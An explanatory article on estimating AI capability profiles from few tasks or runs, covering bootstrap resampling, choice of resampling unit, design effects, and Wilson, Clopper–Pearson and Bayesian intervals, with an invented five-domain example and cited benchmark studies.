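# Estimating AI capability profiles from few tasks or runs: stability, resampling and its limits

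## Capability profiles, small samples and the bootstrap

A capability profile is a set of scores for one AI system, with one score for each domain tested. A domain is a group of tasks meant to test the same ability, such as coding or web use. A task is a single problem, such as fixing a bug, booking a flight on a website or answering a question. AI systems perform unevenly across domains, and a profile records this unevenness, which a single average would hide.

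Many profiles rest on very few tasks, though. With ten tasks in a domain, or three, retesting the same system on new tasks could easily produce a profile of a different shape. The bootstrap, a statistical method from 1979, estimates how much the profile might vary. The evaluator draws new samples from the existing results, recomputes the scores for each sample and measures how much they vary. The method is simple and works for a wide range of statistics, but it cannot make up for tasks that nobody ran.

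### What people use profiles for

Capability profiles can help managers decide which work to give an AI system. A score of 85% on a general test gives them little idea of which jobs the system will do badly. In *Using Profiles of Cognitive Capability to Assess AI Suitability for Workplace Tasks*, Prunty, Tešić and colleagues (2026) compare such a score to knowing that a high jumper cleared 85% of her attempts without knowing the heights of the bars. A coach who knows that she clears two metres and fails above that can predict her next jump. Prunty, Tešić and colleagues scored six AI systems on a set of core cognitive capabilities, asked 410 employees in six occupational domains how much each capability matters in their work, and combined the results into a suitability score. The systems' scores varied more across capabilities than across model families. When scores vary this way, a buyer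 learns more from a profile than from a ranking.

Profiles can also help explain a failure. Suppose an agent in a simulated arena does not fetch a reward hidden behind a wall. It may have poor memory, navigate poorly, or not understand that hidden objects still exist. If it does well on other tasks that need memory and navigation, the third explanation becomes more likely. *Inferring Capabilities from Task Performance with Bayesian Triangulation* (Burden, Voudouris and colleagues, 2023) builds a formal version of this reasoning and applies it to 68 entrants in a competition for such agents, using 69 tasks. Some middling entrants had noticeably different levels of visual and navigational ability. The paper's profiles also include biases, such as a preference for moving left, and a noise level. The simpler profiles discussed here give only the share of tasks solved in each domain.

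A third group of users wants to know how far AI is from human-level generality. Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026), at Google DeepMind, divide general intelligence into ten cognitive faculties and propose scoring each one, so that a system's strengths and weaknesses can be compared with people's. *A Definition of AGI* (2025) took a similar approach to GPT-4 and GPT-5, which newer models have since overtaken. GPT-4 scored 27% overall and GPT-5 scored 57%. GPT-5 received all ten points in two of the ten domains and none in another. Readers will act on the high and low scores in such a profile, so it matters whether a second evaluation would reproduce them.

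### Why the samples stay small

More tasks would help, but good ones are expensive to make, and even a large benchmark can have very few in each domain. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) gives the example of CUAD, a set of 510 legal contracts that law students and attorneys labelled at an estimated cost of about $2 million. It covers 25 types of contract, with around twenty documents for each. FrontierMath, written with more than 60 expert mathematicians, had some 300 problems in 23 categories when the paper was written, and a few of those categories had fewer than three problems.

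Agent tasks, in which a system works through many steps with tools, also cost money on every run. Each step calls the model at least once, and a task can take dozens of steps. *EarlyEval* (2026) puts one pass over SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 software bugs, at several hundred dollars for a frontier model, and one pass over the related SWE-bench Multimodal at more than $2,200 for the most expensive model it priced. PaperBench, in which an agent must replicate 20 machine-learning papers from scratch, costs about $9,500 per evaluation, or about $475 per paper, according to Hugging Face's *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026).

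Repeated runs of agent benchmarks are expensive. The Holistic Agent Leaderboard, a public project that tests agents under common conditions, spent about $40,000 testing nine models on nine benchmarks with a single run of each task (a run is one attempt by one system at one task). Hugging Face estimates that eight runs of everything would cost roughly $320,000. This expense helps explain why most of the agent benchmarks in *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (2026) record one trial per task. Terminal-Bench 2.0 is an exception, with five attempts at each of its 89 tasks.

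*Evaluating More with Less* (2026) covers ten public agent benchmarks with 45 to 607 tasks each. Splitting 45 tasks evenly among five domains leaves nine per domain.

### An invented example

A hypothetical evaluator tests one system in five domains, with ten tasks in each and one run per task. The results are as follows.

| Domain | Tasks solved out of ten | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Coding | 8 | 80% |
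| Maths | 7 | 70% |
| Web use | 5 | 50% |
| Data analysis | 4 | 40% |
| Security | 0 | 0% |

The system solved 24 of 50 tasks, or 48%. Taken at face value, the profile shows that the system is good at programming, middling at web tasks and very poor at security. The evaluator is using these 50 tasks to draw a conclusion about a wider set of tasks, runs or systems, called the target population.

### Where the variation comes from

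The first source of variation is which tasks the evaluator happened to draw. Ten other web tasks might have had a different mix of awkward booking forms and simple searches, and produced a score of 30% or 60%.

The same ten tasks could also have produced a different score if run again. Language models usually choose each successive word partly at random, and in a long task an early difference leads to a different plan. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) ran twelve set-ups ten times each on the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified. Within a single set-up, the best and worst scores differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points. Even when the temperature (the setting that controls random word choice) was zero, the standard deviation could exceed 1.5 points. Noise of this kind shrinks with the square root of the number of tasks, so a standard deviation of 1.5 points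 on 500 tasks corresponds to about 11 points on ten tasks of the same mix, or roughly one task solved or failed by luck.

The evaluator chooses the prompt, the scaffold and the compute limit, and each choice can shift the scores. In *What Does Your Benchmark Really Measure?*, Jo and Wilson (2025) compared scores on the original wording of benchmark questions with scores averaged over many rewordings. They found a systematic gap in 38 of 56 pairings of model and test, reaching 15 points in either direction in the worst cases. The scaffold, the software that gives a model tools and turns its output into actions, can have an even larger effect. Bjarnason and colleagues found that the model Devstral-2 solved 63.5% of tasks under a minimal scaffold and 34.9% under a more elaborate one. *More compute, more capability*, from Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), reports that raising the limit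 on how much computing an agent may use also changes measured capability. Repeating the evaluation with the same prompt, scaffold and limit will not reveal these effects, because they shift every run in the same way.

A statistic computed across a group of models, such as the correlation between two domains, depends on which models are included. Even one system's score can depend on the others. Item response theory, a family of methods from educational testing, estimates the difficulty of tasks and the ability of test-takers together. Burden and colleagues point out that with these methods, a system's estimated ability may change when other systems are added to the data.

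Sälevä, Ataman and Lignos (2025), in *From tests to effect sizes*, measured several of these sources side by side. They had four models answer the same kind of reading questions in multiple languages, with five sampled answers per question. Scores differed between languages with a standard deviation of 5 to 12 points, depending on the model. Redrawing the questions within a language moved a score by only about 0.6 to 1.2 points on average, and redrawing the answers by 0.4 to 0.8. If we treat the languages as domains, the profile's shape stands out clearly from the noise. But getting noise that low takes test sets of at least hundreds of questions, and the invented evaluator has ten.

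### Sampling error, standard errors and intervals

Suppose the system would solve 60% of all the web tasks in the target population. On ten tasks drawn at random, it would solve exactly six only about one time in four. The difference between its score and the true rate is the sampling error. Nobody can know the size of this error in a given study without knowing the true rate.

What the evaluator can estimate is its typical size. The standard error is the standard deviation that the score would show across many repetitions of the study, each with newly drawn tasks. For a share p of successes in n independent tasks the usual estimate is

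√(p(1 − p)/n)

and for web use that gives √(0.5 × 0.5/10) ≈ 0.158, or about 16 percentage points.

A confidence interval turns this into a range. The textbook 95% interval is the score plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, which for web use runs from 19% to 81%. It relies on the central limit theorem (the "CLT" in the title by Bowyer and colleagues), by which averages of large samples approximately follow a bell curve. If many evaluators repeated the study and each calculated an interval this way, about 95% of the intervals should contain the true value. People often take "95%" to mean the probability that the true value lies in the one interval they have, which is a different claim and needs a different method.

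Coverage is the share of intervals that contain the true value, and it can be lower than the stated level. Checking it requires knowing the true value, so Bowyer and colleagues used simulated data. They picked 100 true success rates and generated 200 data sets for each rate at each of four sample sizes, 80,000 in all. They then counted how often each kind of interval contained the true rate.

### The bootstrap, step by step

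If the evaluator could draw a thousand fresh sets of ten web tasks, there would be no need for formulas: the scatter of the thousand scores would be the answer. That costs too much. The idea in Efron (1979), in *Bootstrap Methods*, was to draw the fresh sets from the observed sample instead. For the web-use score the procedure goes like this:

1. Write down the ten results, 1 for each task solved and 0 for each failure. Here that makes five ones and five zeros.
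2. Draw one result at random, note it and put it back. Do this ten times.
3. Average the ten results.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until there are 10,000 averages.
5. Sort the averages and read off the 2.5th and 97.5th percentiles. The range between them is the 95% bootstrap percentile interval.

Suppose the system solved tasks 1 to 5 and failed tasks 6 to 10. One resample might consist of tasks 7, 2, 9, 7, 4, 10, 2, 6, 1 and 7. Task 7 appears three times, task 2 twice, and tasks 3, 5 and 8 are missing. Four of the ten draws are successes, so this resample averages 40%. Each result has to be put back after it is drawn, because otherwise every resample would contain the same ten results and average 50%.

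For web use, the interval is 20% to 80%. It can be checked without a computer because the data are all ones and zeros, which Efron used as his simplest example. Each draw is a success with a probability equal to the observed score, so the number of successes in a resample follows the binomial distribution, as coin tosses do. About 97.9% of resamples have between two and eight successes. The variance of the resample averages is p(1 − p)/n, as in the formula above, so the bootstrap standard error is again 0.158.

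For a plain success rate, the bootstrap takes more work to get about the same result as a standard formula. It is more useful for statistics whose uncertainty has no convenient formula, such as a median, a ranking or the gap between a system's best and worst domains. The evaluator computes that statistic instead of the average in step 3 and leaves steps 1, 2, 4 and 5 unchanged.

The bootstrap assumes that the sample represents the target population. In the web-use case, this means assuming that the system solves exactly half of all web tasks. A system with a true rate of 30% would still succeed on five or more of ten random tasks about 15% of the time. The bootstrap would then describe scatter around 50%, and nothing in the data would reveal the error. Hesterberg (2014), in *What Teachers Should Know about the Bootstrap*, illustrates the role of sample size with five samples of 50 from one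 population and five samples of nine from another. The bootstrap distributions from the samples of 50 had similar spreads and shapes, while those from the samples of nine varied substantially, as did the widths of their intervals. The percentile interval also tends to be too short in small samples. In one set of tests in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026), nominal 95% intervals covered the true value only 69% of the time with fifteen pass-or-fail items.

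The sample standing in for the population must also be drawn roughly at random. If an evaluator chose ten web tasks because a script could mark them, the sample represents easily marked tasks, and resampling it gives no information about a capability that none of the ten required.

### Measuring instability and reducing it

To "stabilise" a profile can mean finding out how unstable it is, or it can mean making it less so. Resampling only does the finding out. Hesterberg puts the principle as "Inference, Not Better Estimates": the bootstrap averages cluster around the observed score and not around the true rate, however many of them there are. If the ten web tasks happened to be easy ones, the average of 10,000 resamples will be too high by the same amount as the original score. (There are exceptions, such as random forests, which average predictions over many resamples to smooth out a crude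 prediction method. A simple success rate has no such crudeness to smooth.)

Taking more resamples reduces only the noise from the simulation itself. With 100 resamples, the centre of the bootstrap distribution for web use would vary by about 1.6 percentage points between runs of the program. With 10,000 that falls to 0.16 points, and with a million to 0.016, but the standard error of the score stays at 16 points. Hesterberg considers 1,000 resamples adequate for rough work and recommends 10,000 or more when accuracy matters. For a profile built on ten tasks per domain, there is little reason to use more than 10,000.

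If the evaluator draws larger resamples, say forty results at a time from the ten, the standard error drops to about 8 points. Hesterberg allows this as a what-if calculation, since it forecasts how precise a study with forty tasks would be. But he warns against reporting the narrower interval as a real one, because it would imply more precision than the original sample provides. To achieve a standard error of about 8 points, the evaluator has to run thirty more web tasks.

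## Choosing what to resample

When each task has one run, drawing a result is the same as drawing a task. When tasks have several runs each, the evaluator has to choose a resampling unit, which is what gets drawn as a whole in each resample. The unit can be a run, a task, a group of related tasks or a model, and the choice can change the interval a great deal.

Suppose the evaluator now runs each of the ten web-use tasks five times. The system solves tasks 1 to 5 every time and never solves tasks 6 to 10. Its score is still 50%, now from 50 runs. The bootstrap can give three different standard errors for that score.

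| What the evaluator draws | Standard error |
|---|---|
| 50 runs from the pool of 50 | 0.07 |
| Ten tasks, each with its five runs | 0.16 |
| Five runs within each of the ten tasks | 0 |

Resampling tasks simulates a new test of the same kind with ten other web tasks. The standard error is 0.16, the same as with one run per task, because the extra forty runs gave no information about other tasks. Resampling runs within fixed tasks simulates a rerun of the same test. The standard error is then zero because all five runs of each task ended the same way. The figure of 0.07 would be right for 50 different tasks with one run each, but the evaluator ran ten tasks five times each.

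The zero is too optimistic. A system with a 90% chance of solving a task will solve it five times out of five 59% of the time, and redrawing five identical results cannot reveal the 10% chance of failure. On average, redrawing k runs within a task recovers only (k − 1)/k of the variance between runs, which is 80% with five runs, two-thirds with three and nothing with one. An evaluator who ran every task once therefore cannot use resampling to estimate how much the results would vary on a rerun.

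Resampling models helps evaluators judge whether a claim extends to models they didn't test. If the evaluator had tested eight models and found that the good coders were also good at maths, resampling the models would show how much that pattern depends on which eight they were. With a single system, there are no models to resample, and the profile describes only that system.

### How much a repeated run is worth

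Most real data fall somewhere between runs that always agree and runs that have nothing to do with each other. The intraclass correlation (ICC) measures where. It is the share of the total variance in run results that comes from differences between tasks:

ICC = variance between tasks / (variance between tasks + variance between runs of the same task)

In the web-use example, the ICC is 1. If it were 0, knowing a run's task would not help predict its result.

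The ICC shows how far the pooled calculation goes wrong. With n tasks and k runs of each, the average for one task has a variance equal to the between-task variance plus the between-run variance divided by k. Dividing that by n gives the variance of the score. If σ² stands for the total variance of a single run, the result can be written as

variance of the score = σ²/(nk) × [1 + (k − 1) × ICC]

The part before the bracket is what an evaluator gets by treating all nk runs as independent. Statisticians call the bracket the design effect. In the example it is 1 + 4 × 1 = 5, so the true standard error is √5 times the pooled one, or 0.16 instead of 0.07. Dividing the number of runs by the design effect gives the number of independent runs that would provide the same precision, here 50/5 = 10.

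*CLAWSBENCH* (Li, Choe and colleagues, 2026) reports an ICC of 0.48 for a real agent benchmark, based on a pilot with 30 runs per task. The benchmark tests office assistants on mock versions of Gmail, Slack and three other services. In the main experiment, each system attempted each of the 44 tasks five times. Twenty tasks count towards the success rate and the other 24 test for unsafe actions. With five runs per task, the design effect is 1 + 4 × 0.48 = 2.92, so the 100 runs behind a success rate are equivalent to about 34 independent runs, and the pooled standard error is too small by a factor of 1.7.

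Li and colleagues therefore used a cluster bootstrap, which draws whole tasks and never separates a task's runs:

1. Mark each run as a success if its score is at least 0.8.
2. Work out the success rate for each task across its five runs.
3. Draw 20 of the 20 task rates with replacement and average them.
4. Repeat 10,000 times and read off the 95% percentile interval.

Claude Opus 4.6, the best model in the common set-up, succeeded 63% of the time, with an interval from 42% to 82%. The pooled formula would have given a margin of about 9 points either side, which the pilot's design effect widens to 16. The actual margin is about 20 points, close to the 21 that 20 tasks would give if all five runs of each task agreed. Opus's runs of the same task were probably more alike than those in the pilot, which used a weaker model, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite. Of all 44 tasks, Opus passed 22 in at least 60%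 of its runs, never passed 16, and fell in between on six. An ICC from one system's pilot is useful for planning, but another system can have a different ICC on the same tasks.

The paper describes its method as conservative because it treats each task as the independent unit. The method is conservative for a claim about those same 20 tasks. But if the claim is about office tasks in general, resampling tasks is the right calculation rather than a conservative one, assuming that the 20 resemble a random sample of such tasks.

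### Tasks that come in groups

Tasks can be alike, just as runs can. The ten web tasks might use only four websites. If the system cannot operate the date picker on one of them, it will fail every booking task there, and the results will count one failure several times. Such data are nested, because each run belongs to one task and each task belongs to one group, in this case a website. A hierarchical bootstrap resamples the groups first, then the tasks within each group, then the runs within each task.

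1. Draw as many groups as there are in the data, with replacement.
2. Within each drawn group, draw as many tasks as the group contains, with replacement.
3. Within each drawn task, draw as many runs as the task has, with replacement.
4. Compute the score from the runs drawn, and repeat the whole procedure 10,000 times.

If the same website comes up twice in step 1, the evaluator treats it as two websites and draws a new sample of its tasks each time. METR, an organisation that measures the length of tasks that AI agents can complete, resamples task families, tasks and attempts in this way.

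The evaluator can also hold a level fixed. In the invented profile, the five domains were chosen deliberately rather than sampled from all possible domains, so each resample should contain ten tasks from each. Drawing 50 tasks with replacement from all 50 together would produce some resamples with six coding tasks and fourteen web tasks, and this changing mix would add variation to the overall score that is unrelated to the system.

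D'Oro, Silwal and colleagues at Meta (2026) ran the largest test of these choices on agents in *Computer Use at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice*. Their benchmark, DigiWorld, has 15 Android apps, each with a number of scenarios, such as sending money to a contact. The same scenario can start from different account data, colour themes and opening screens, and the agent can attempt each combination several times. The title refers to a 2021 reinforcement learning paper by Agarwal and colleagues, which D'Oro and colleagues credit with showing that average scores over a handful of Atari games ranked agents unreliably, and with proposing bootstrap intervals that resample within fixed groups.

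To see which levels matter, they simulated 200 evaluations with known true success rates. Each had 15 apps, eight scenarios per app, 27 starting conditions per scenario and three runs per condition. They based the size of the differences between apps, scenarios and conditions on real DigiWorld results. They then measured how often the 95% intervals contained the true success rate.

| What each resample redraws | Coverage |
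|---|---|
| Runs | 17% |
| Runs and starting conditions | 56% |
| Runs, starting conditions and scenarios | 95% |

Resampling only the runs produced intervals that missed the true value five times out of six, even though each interval was based on nearly 10,000 simulated runs. This happened because scenarios differ in difficulty. Within the same app, scenarios' success rates had a standard deviation of about 25 percentage points, and only resampling the scenarios captures that variation.

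Resampling at more levels can make intervals too wide, though. A task's observed average already includes the noise from its runs, so resampling whole tasks accounts for that noise, and also resampling the runs within each task counts most of it again. This double counting hardly matters when most of the variation comes from differences between tasks, as in the simulation above. In a second simulation, with much smaller differences between scenarios, the full procedure's 95% intervals covered the true value 100% of the time and were five times as wide as those from resampling runs alone, which covered it 60% of the time. The full procedure's intervals were too wide, probably because of the double counting. An evaluator with plenty of groups or tasks can avoid the problem by resampling only at the highest level that varies and keeping everything below it intact.

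The 15 apps stayed fixed throughout. D'Oro and colleagues argue that the apps are a curated set, not a random sample, and holding them fixed also gives each app equal weight. The resulting intervals therefore apply only to these 15 apps. An interval for how well an agent would do on phone apps in general would have to be wider. In the simulation, the apps' success rates ran from 16% to 62%. If they were spread evenly over that range, resampling the apps as well would raise the standard error of the overall score from about 2 points to about 4.

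They also tested how bad intervals affect someone choosing a model for each app, which is close to how a manager would use a profile. On three apps, there was a clear winner between Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3 Pro under the textbook intervals, but the ranking was too uncertain under the hierarchical bootstrap. For each app, they calculated the expected loss by multiplying the chance of choosing the worse model by the true gap between the two. The total loss across apps was 9.8% with the textbook intervals and 6.0% with the bootstrap.

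### Redrawing only the runs

Some researchers redraw only the runs on purpose. *Dynamic Risk Assessments for Offensive Cybersecurity Agents* (Wei, Stroebl and colleagues, 2025) studied how far an attacker with a small computing budget could improve a hacking agent. The agent worked on capture-the-flag challenges, which are security puzzles in which the solver must find a hidden string. By default it attempted each challenge twelve times, and the score was the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds. In each of 5,000 resamples, the researchers redrew the attempts within each challenge, recomputed the score, and kept the challenges fixed.

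They name two sources of variance, the attempts and the difficulty of the challenges, but leave out the second because the distribution of difficulty was the same in all their experiments. That is reasonable for claiming that a modification helped on these challenges, of which the main test set had 36, but it does not support the same claim about other challenges. A modification might help a great deal with cryptography and do nothing for web exploits, so its gain on a new set would depend on how many of each the set contains, and an analysis that holds the challenges fixed does not account for this.

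### Two systems on the same tasks

When two systems, or two versions of one system, attempt the same tasks, the evaluator can use paired resampling, which means drawing tasks and keeping both systems' results for each task together. Suppose a second system solves web tasks 1 to 7, and both systems have one run per task. The second system leads by 20 points, all from tasks 6 and 7.

Because both systems took the same ten tasks, the evaluator can use a paired resample, drawing ten task numbers and subtracting the first system's result from the second's on each. In the original results, this difference is 0 on eight tasks and 1 on two, so the standard error of the lead is √(0.2 × 0.8/10) ≈ 0.13. Drawing tasks separately for each system gives a larger standard error, √((0.25 + 0.21)/10) ≈ 0.21, because one system could draw many hard tasks while the other draws many easy ones. The 95% percentile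 interval from the paired resample runs from 0 to 50 points, which still includes no difference.

The variance of a difference is the sum of the two variances minus twice the covariance, which measures how much the two systems' scores rise and fall together. Paired resampling accounts for the covariance automatically. Sälevä and colleagues used resampling to compare language models because they had no separate estimate of the covariance. If each task has several runs, the evaluator averages each system's runs on that task before subtracting. There is no reason to pair individual runs, because one system's third run normally has no connection to the other's third run.

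How much pairing helps depends on the data. In *Evaluating Agents Across Runtime Contracts*, May, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) trained a small model to solve puzzles by writing Python code over several turns. On 25 test puzzles, a version trained in an environment that kept its variables between turns reached 0.77 of the best possible score when the variables persisted and 0.61 when the environment wiped them after each turn. The separate intervals, 0.66 to 0.86 and 0.45 to 0.77, overlap a good deal. The paired interval for the drop in score runs from 0.00 to 0.32, a width of 0.32. Treating the two scores as independent would have given a width of about 0.38, so pairing narrowed the interval by about a sixth.

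Overlapping intervals are therefore weak evidence that two systems are equally good. D'Oro and colleagues conclude from broadly overlapping intervals that the difference between Claude and Gemini on DigiWorld is not statistically meaningful. Both models attempted the same 387 scenarios, so a paired interval for the difference would have been a more sensitive test. Li and colleagues used a paired rank test to compare models task by task on ClawsBench. None of the differences between the top five models, whose success rates ranged from 53% to 63%, remained significant after correction for the number of comparisons.

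### When the same seeds or models meet the same tasks

Paired resampling holds the two systems fixed and varies the tasks, but sometimes both should vary. May and colleagues trained their agents with three random seeds (a seed is the number that fixes the random choices in training) and tested all of them on the same eight puzzles. They wanted a result that would hold for other seeds and other puzzles. Such data are called crossed because agents from every seed attempt every task, so the results form a table with seeds as rows and tasks as columns. A table of models by tasks has the same form.

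The hierarchical bootstrap goes wrong here. If the evaluator draws seeds and then draws puzzles separately within each seed, a single resample contains three unrelated sets of eight puzzles. The calculation behaves as if there were 24 puzzles, and the part of the variance that comes from puzzle difficulty comes out at a third of its proper size. A crossed bootstrap, sometimes called the pigeonhole bootstrap, avoids this:

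1. Draw three seeds with replacement.
2. Draw eight puzzles with replacement, once for the whole table.
3. Keep the score in every cell where a drawn seed meets a drawn puzzle, repeating cells where necessary.
4. Compute the statistic from those 24 cells, and start again from step 1.

Even this scheme is not exact. Consider a simple average over S seeds and T tasks, in which each score is the sum of a seed effect, a task effect and leftover noise particular to that cell. The true variance of the average is

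σ²(seed)/S + σ²(task)/T + σ²(noise)/(ST)

On average, the crossed bootstrap multiplies the seed part by 1 − 1/S, the task part by 1 − 1/T and the noise part by (2 − 1/S)(2 − 1/T) − 1. In a large table the first two factors are close to 1 and the last is close to 3. The interval therefore tends to be too wide, but usually only slightly, because the noise part is small when ST is large.

With three seeds and eight puzzles, the factors are about 0.67, 0.88 and 2.1. The interval could therefore be too narrow or too wide, depending on which source of variance dominates, and three seeds are too few to estimate that well. On average, one resample in nine draws the same seed all three times.

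May and colleagues are similarly cautious about their own crossed interval. Their statistic measures how much more harm wiping variables does when the environment allows 25 tool calls per turn instead of 80, minus the same difference for agents trained without persistent variables. It was 0.45, with an interval from 0.13 to 0.71, but they write that they do not rely on this interval because it comes from only three seeds and eight puzzles. They give more weight to the effect being positive for every seed, at 0.37, 0.47 and 0.51. This is only modest evidence, because three independent seeds would all come out positive one time in eight if there were no real effect, and these seeds were not fully independent because they shared the same puzzles. An evaluation with 25 puzzles but only one seed gave 0.31, with an interval from 0.04 to 0.57. That interval comes from resampling only the puzzles,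 so it applies to new puzzles for agents trained with that seed.

### Matching the unit to the claim

An evaluator who writes down the intended claim before resampling can usually tell from it which unit to resample, because the resampling has to redraw whatever the claim generalizes to.

| Intended claim | Resampling unit |
|---|---|
| The system would score about the same if it repeated this test | Runs, within each task |
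| It would score about the same on new tasks of this kind | Tasks, each with all its runs |
| It would score about the same on new websites or apps | Groups of tasks, each with all its tasks and runs |
| One system is better than another on tasks of this kind | Tasks, with both systems' results kept together |
| A pattern holds for other models on these tasks | Models, each with all its scores |
| A result holds for other seeds or models and for other tasks | Seeds or models, and tasks, drawn independently |

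## Intervals for domain scores that rest on few tasks

Resampling the right unit can still give a bad interval if there are few units to draw from. Percentile intervals are too narrow in small samples, and when a system fails every task in a domain, the interval has zero width. Several older methods handle this case better and take less work.

### Why the bootstrap interval is too narrow

The bootstrap uses the sample's spread, which tends to be too small because a sample's results lie closer to their own average than to the true one. For an average of n results, the bootstrap standard error is √((n − 1)/n) times what it should be, which is 0.95 for ten tasks, 0.89 for five and 0.82 for three. Dividing by this factor raises the standard error for web use from 15.8 to 16.7 percentage points.

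For a domain score, n is the number of tasks in that domain, however many the whole test contains. Hesterberg recalls a British government survey of welfare cheating with only two people in each stratum. Bootstrapping the survey data would have given a standard error about 29% too small.

Unlike the t interval taught in statistics courses, the percentile interval also makes no allowance for error in the estimated spread. Hesterberg calculates the combined effect for scores that follow a bell curve. A nominal 95% interval should miss the true average 2.5% of the time on each side, but it misses 4.8% of the time with ten scores and 7.7% with five.

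Very small samples also have few distinct resamples. Ignoring order, there are 10 for three results, 126 for five and 92,378 for ten. If a domain has three tasks marked with partial credit, one resample in 27, or 3.7%, consists of the lowest score three times. That is more than the 2.5% that a 95% interval cuts off at each end, so the interval runs from the lowest score to the highest. If the scores come from a symmetric distribution, the interval's actual coverage is 75%, because all three scores fall on the same side of the mean a quarter of the time. With three pass-or-fail tasks, the interval is either 0% to 100% or a single point.

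For pass-or-fail tasks in general, the bigger problem is that the estimated spread depends on the score. The standard error √(p(1 − p)/n) shrinks to zero as p approaches 0 or 1. A system with a true success rate of 10% fails all ten tasks in 35% of ten-task studies, and the interval in those studies runs from 0% to 0%. The interval includes 10% if the system solves between one and four tasks. It solves more than four in fewer than one study in 500, so coverage is about 65%.

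### Ten failures out of ten

The invented system solved none of its ten security tasks. Every resample therefore contains ten zeros, and the bootstrap interval is [0, 0]. The textbook interval is the same, because its standard error is √(0 × 1/10) = 0. Yet a system that could solve 20% of such tasks would fail all ten about one time in nine.

The Wilson interval, from 1927, avoids the collapse by changing where the standard error comes from. The textbook method calculates it from the observed score. Wilson's interval contains every candidate rate θ for which the observed score lies within 1.96 standard errors, with the standard error calculated from θ. Writing z for 1.96, its two ends are

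[p + z²/(2n) ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/(4n²))] / (1 + z²/n)

When p = 0, the lower end is zero and the upper end simplifies to z²/(n + z²). For the security domain that is 3.84/13.84, or 27.8%.

The Clopper–Pearson interval, from 1934, uses exact binomial probabilities instead of a bell curve. Its upper end is the true success rate at which a result as low as the observed one would have a 2.5% chance. A system with success rate θ fails all of ten independent tasks with probability (1 − θ)¹⁰. Setting this equal to 0.025 gives θ = 1 − 0.025^(1/10), or 30.8%.

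A Bayesian interval starts from a prior, a distribution that describes which true rates are plausible before the test. The uniform prior treats all rates from 0% to 100% as equally plausible. After s successes and f failures, the updated distribution is Beta(1 + s, 1 + f), which here is Beta(1, 11). The upper end of the interval is the point with 2.5% of the probability above it, 1 − 0.025^(1/11), or 28.5%. Given the prior, the true rate has a 95% probability of lying in the interval.

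The next table gives all five domains in percentages.

| Domain | Solved | Bootstrap | Wilson | Bayesian, uniform prior | Clopper–Pearson |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | 8 | 50–100 | 49–94 | 48–94 | 44–97 |
| Maths | 7 | 40–100 | 40–89 | 39–89 | 35–93 |
| Web use | 5 | 20–80 | 24–76 | 23–77 | 19–81 |
| Data analysis | 4 | 10–70 | 17–69 | 17–69 | 12–74 |
| Security | 0 | 0–0 | 0–28 | 0–28 | 0–31 |

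The bootstrap causes no problems for scores in the middle of the scale, and for web use its interval is even wider than Wilson's. It fails at the ends of the scale, where readers look for a profile's strengths and weaknesses.

If the system had tried each of the ten security tasks five times and failed every time, treating the 50 runs as independent would give a Clopper–Pearson upper limit of 7.1%. But if runs of the same task always agree, the correct limit is still 30.8%. When every run fails, the results can't show how alike runs of the same task are, so the evaluator should count ten tasks rather than 50 runs, which gives a safe limit in either case. This limit applies only to tasks like those ten and to the set-up used.

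### How the intervals perform in simulated evaluations

Bowyer and colleagues compared these methods on simulated tests of 3, 10, 30 and 100 questions, drawing each true success rate uniformly between 0% and 100%. For each simulated data set, they calculated intervals at 100 confidence levels from 80% to 99.5%, using a textbook interval, a percentile bootstrap with 10,000 resamples, a Bayesian interval with a uniform prior, a Wilson interval and a Clopper–Pearson interval. They repeated the experiment with five random seeds.

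The textbook and bootstrap intervals contained the true rate less often than their stated level, especially in the smaller tests. Even with 100 questions, the 95% textbook intervals contained it only 92.5% of the time. Coverage for the Wilson and Bayesian intervals stayed close to the stated level at every test size. Coverage for the Clopper–Pearson intervals never fell below that level, but the intervals were wider than necessary. At any given level of actual coverage, the textbook and bootstrap intervals were also wider than those from the better methods.

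Most of the shortfall comes from zero-width intervals, which occur when a system fails or passes every question. If all true rates are equally likely, so are all n + 1 scores from 0 to n, and these two scores occur in half of all studies with three questions, 18% with ten and 2% with 100. With ten questions, the percentile bootstrap's average coverage is about 78%, and these two scores account for almost all of the 17-point shortfall. The shortfall would be much smaller for an evaluator whose systems score between 30% and 70%.

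The simulation favours the Bayesian method because it draws the true rates from the same uniform distribution that the method assumes, which guarantees correct average coverage. Bowyer and colleagues checked how much this mattered by drawing the true rates from narrower distributions centred on 50%, 83% and 17%. The Bayesian intervals became too wide in small tests, which is safer than being too narrow, and the problem faded fairly quickly as the tests grew. Wilson's interval uses no prior and also did well, so the case against the textbook interval does not depend on accepting Bayesian methods.

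For questions that come in groups, such as several questions about one passage, the simulation gave each group its own success rate, scattered around the overall one. The textbook interval, a version of it adjusted for groups and the bootstrap all had the wrong coverage in small tests. Only a Bayesian method that modelled the groups reached the stated level at all sizes. It had a similar advantage to the one above, since the scatter between groups came from the distribution it assumed. It kept its coverage when Bowyer and colleagues fixed the overall rate at 50%, 80% or 95%, but the scatter still came from that distribution, so its coverage is less certain for groups that differ in some other way.

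They also compared pairs of models. When the two models' results were independent, the textbook interval for the difference covered the true gap far too rarely in small tests, while the Bayesian interval did well. Inverting Fisher's exact test, the standard alternative for the odds ratio (another measure of the gap), guaranteed enough coverage but produced very wide intervals. When both models answered the same questions, every non-Bayesian method had much too little coverage in small tests, even those that used the pairing. But when the two models were equally good, the paired textbook and paired Bayesian intervals had very similar coverage. The Bayesian interval had better coverage as the gap grew.

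### When the textbook interval is good enough

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, argues for the textbook method. He treats the questions in a test as a random draw from a much larger unseen set and recommends reporting a standard error beside every score. He considers the bootstrap unnecessary for a score based on "a large number of questions" unless the sampling scheme or the statistic is complicated.

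He warns mainly about questions that come in groups, such as several questions on one passage. For these he adds to the variance the product of the deviations for each pair of questions in the same group. If a model tends to get all the questions in a group right or all of them wrong, these products are positive and the standard error grows. On DROP, a reading test with many questions per passage, it rose from 0.44 to 1.34 points for Anthropic's models. It nearly doubled on MGSM, which has the same maths questions in several languages, but rose by only a tenth on the reading test RACE-H.

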